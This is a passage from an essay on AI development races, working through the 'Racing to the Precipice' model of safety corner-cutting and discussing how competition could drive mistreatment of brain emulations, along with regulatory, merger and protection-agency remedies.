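*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can make developers careless. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

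Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

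or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. A larger μ makes disaster less likely because skill matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, if the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

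The model concerns safety, and ethics may do worse than safety in a race. The teams keep some precautions because a careless winner risks suffering its own disaster, which the ε/n term represents. Mistreating variants does not in itself expose a team to that risk, because the variants suffer the harm. Unless the team cares about them or somebody punishes it, even a small gain in speed is a reason to mistreat them. The risk of disaster discourages mistreatment only when mistreatment also makes the product less safe, for example by turning edited researchers against the people who tested them.

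Fear of a shared catastrophe may not restrain a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the risk of coming second makes waiting worth so little. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a competitor's own interests, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The disagreement matters because a team can use its rivals as an excuse only if they will behave the same way whatever it does.

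One excuse for carelessness is that if the team holds back, someone worse will win. Suppose a careless programme would harm 900 variants, a careful one 50, and a ruthless rival 10,000. If the team has an 80 per cent chance of winning when careless and 70 per cent when careful, the excuse holds on these invented figures, because carelessness leads to 2,720 expected victims and care to 3,035.

Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning is self-fulfilling. Companies create the competition they fear when they all act on it, and much of the pressure would disappear if they all ignored it. In the example, if the team's carelessness makes the rival less careful too, so that it harms 12,000 variants instead of 10,000, carelessness produces 3,120 expected victims, more than care does. Bradley and Saad don't think the argument's being self-fulfilling settles the matter, since the ethics of technological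 races is difficult, but they hold that the front runner has a special duty not to contribute to a dangerous race.

A front runner with a four-year lead also has a weaker excuse than it may claim. The strategy is attractive because of that lead, which is long enough for the team to spend 22 days on a staged test. If care lowers its chance of winning only from 80 to 79 per cent, the careful programme has about 2,140 expected victims and is better even if the rival never responds. A team with a lead of only a few weeks could make the excuse more honestly, but it could no longer promise thousands of years of safety research.

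### Changing the race

Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, thinks nobody can stop people from pursuing an idea once they have it, but hopes they can build guardrails. One way is to agree on common rules, so that no company loses by following them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, and suggest that the teams could then agree to take more care than competition would otherwise allow. If a company can secretly run 3,000 copies over a weekend, trust won't be enough, and inspectors would need access to its computers and records.

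Chomanski doubts that a central regulator would protect emulations well. Companies with money at stake could capture a licensing system. Chomanski also finds little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects, and cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Voters could challenge a bad regulator, but many know little about policy and may not care about emulations. These are reasons to expect a regulator to fail some emulations, but they don't show that emulations would be better off without one. A rule that all rivals must follow can reduce the pressure to cheat even if inspectors miss some cases.

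Governments and companies could also refuse to use results from abusive trials. Since 2018 the European Union's Horizon 2020 research fund has tried to discourage ethics dumping by requiring projects to follow a code of conduct. For edits, the refusal would have to cover commercial use as well as publication. The Kunming monkey study was published in a journal despite the Western rejections, and a company with a secret edit does not need to publish. If customers would not hire researchers who carried the edit, the company would have less to gain from the trials. Governments and companies should still heed warnings, however. If an abusive trial reveals that an edit causes psychosis, ignoring the result would only lead another team to harm more copies finding out.

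Merging the rivals into a single controlled project would remove the race and much of the repeated testing. In the earlier example, one team gave harmful edits to 480 human copies even after screening on mice. Five secretive companies testing the same candidates would give them to 2,400. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors. Companies that stayed separate could still share a list of harmful edits without revealing how close they were to success. In the model, knowing about rivals' progress raises the risk.

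However, a single project would leave the emulations with nowhere else to go and keep every volunteer's file in one place. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. An emulation would be just as tempting a target. Eckersley and Sandberg favour open research on emulation if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but warn that openness may be more dangerous if they can't. Without secure computers, people's emulated minds could be stolen whether the research is open or confined to a single project.

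Chomanski prefers competition among protectors. Emulations who earn money could pay agencies to guard them and switch to another if the first did a poor job. Agencies looking for customers would have a reason to search for secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring electricity use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would have to compete for their taxes by offering strong protections. This would reverse the incentive behind ethics dumping, in which laboratories choose the jurisdiction and countries can compete for them by offering weak rules.

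A test variant is in no position to choose, because it has no income, may exist for only a month, and runs on the team's machines. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before their scan. Even if it does not, the volunteer for the working-memory trials could make her scan conditional on the agency's right to inspect every run and remove any copy that asks to leave. The team would have to accept those terms to get her file, but a thief would not. Careful volunteers would also lose their influence if rival teams could always find someone who asked for less, so this kind of competition would still need a common minimum standard.

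Emulated mice can't sign contracts. Extending existing law to them might not help much. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most. Chomanski suggests instead letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for finding abuse, but it would also give them a financial interest in abuse occurring. Companies that insured laboratories against such suits might discourage abuse by charging more to laboratories that treated their animals badly.
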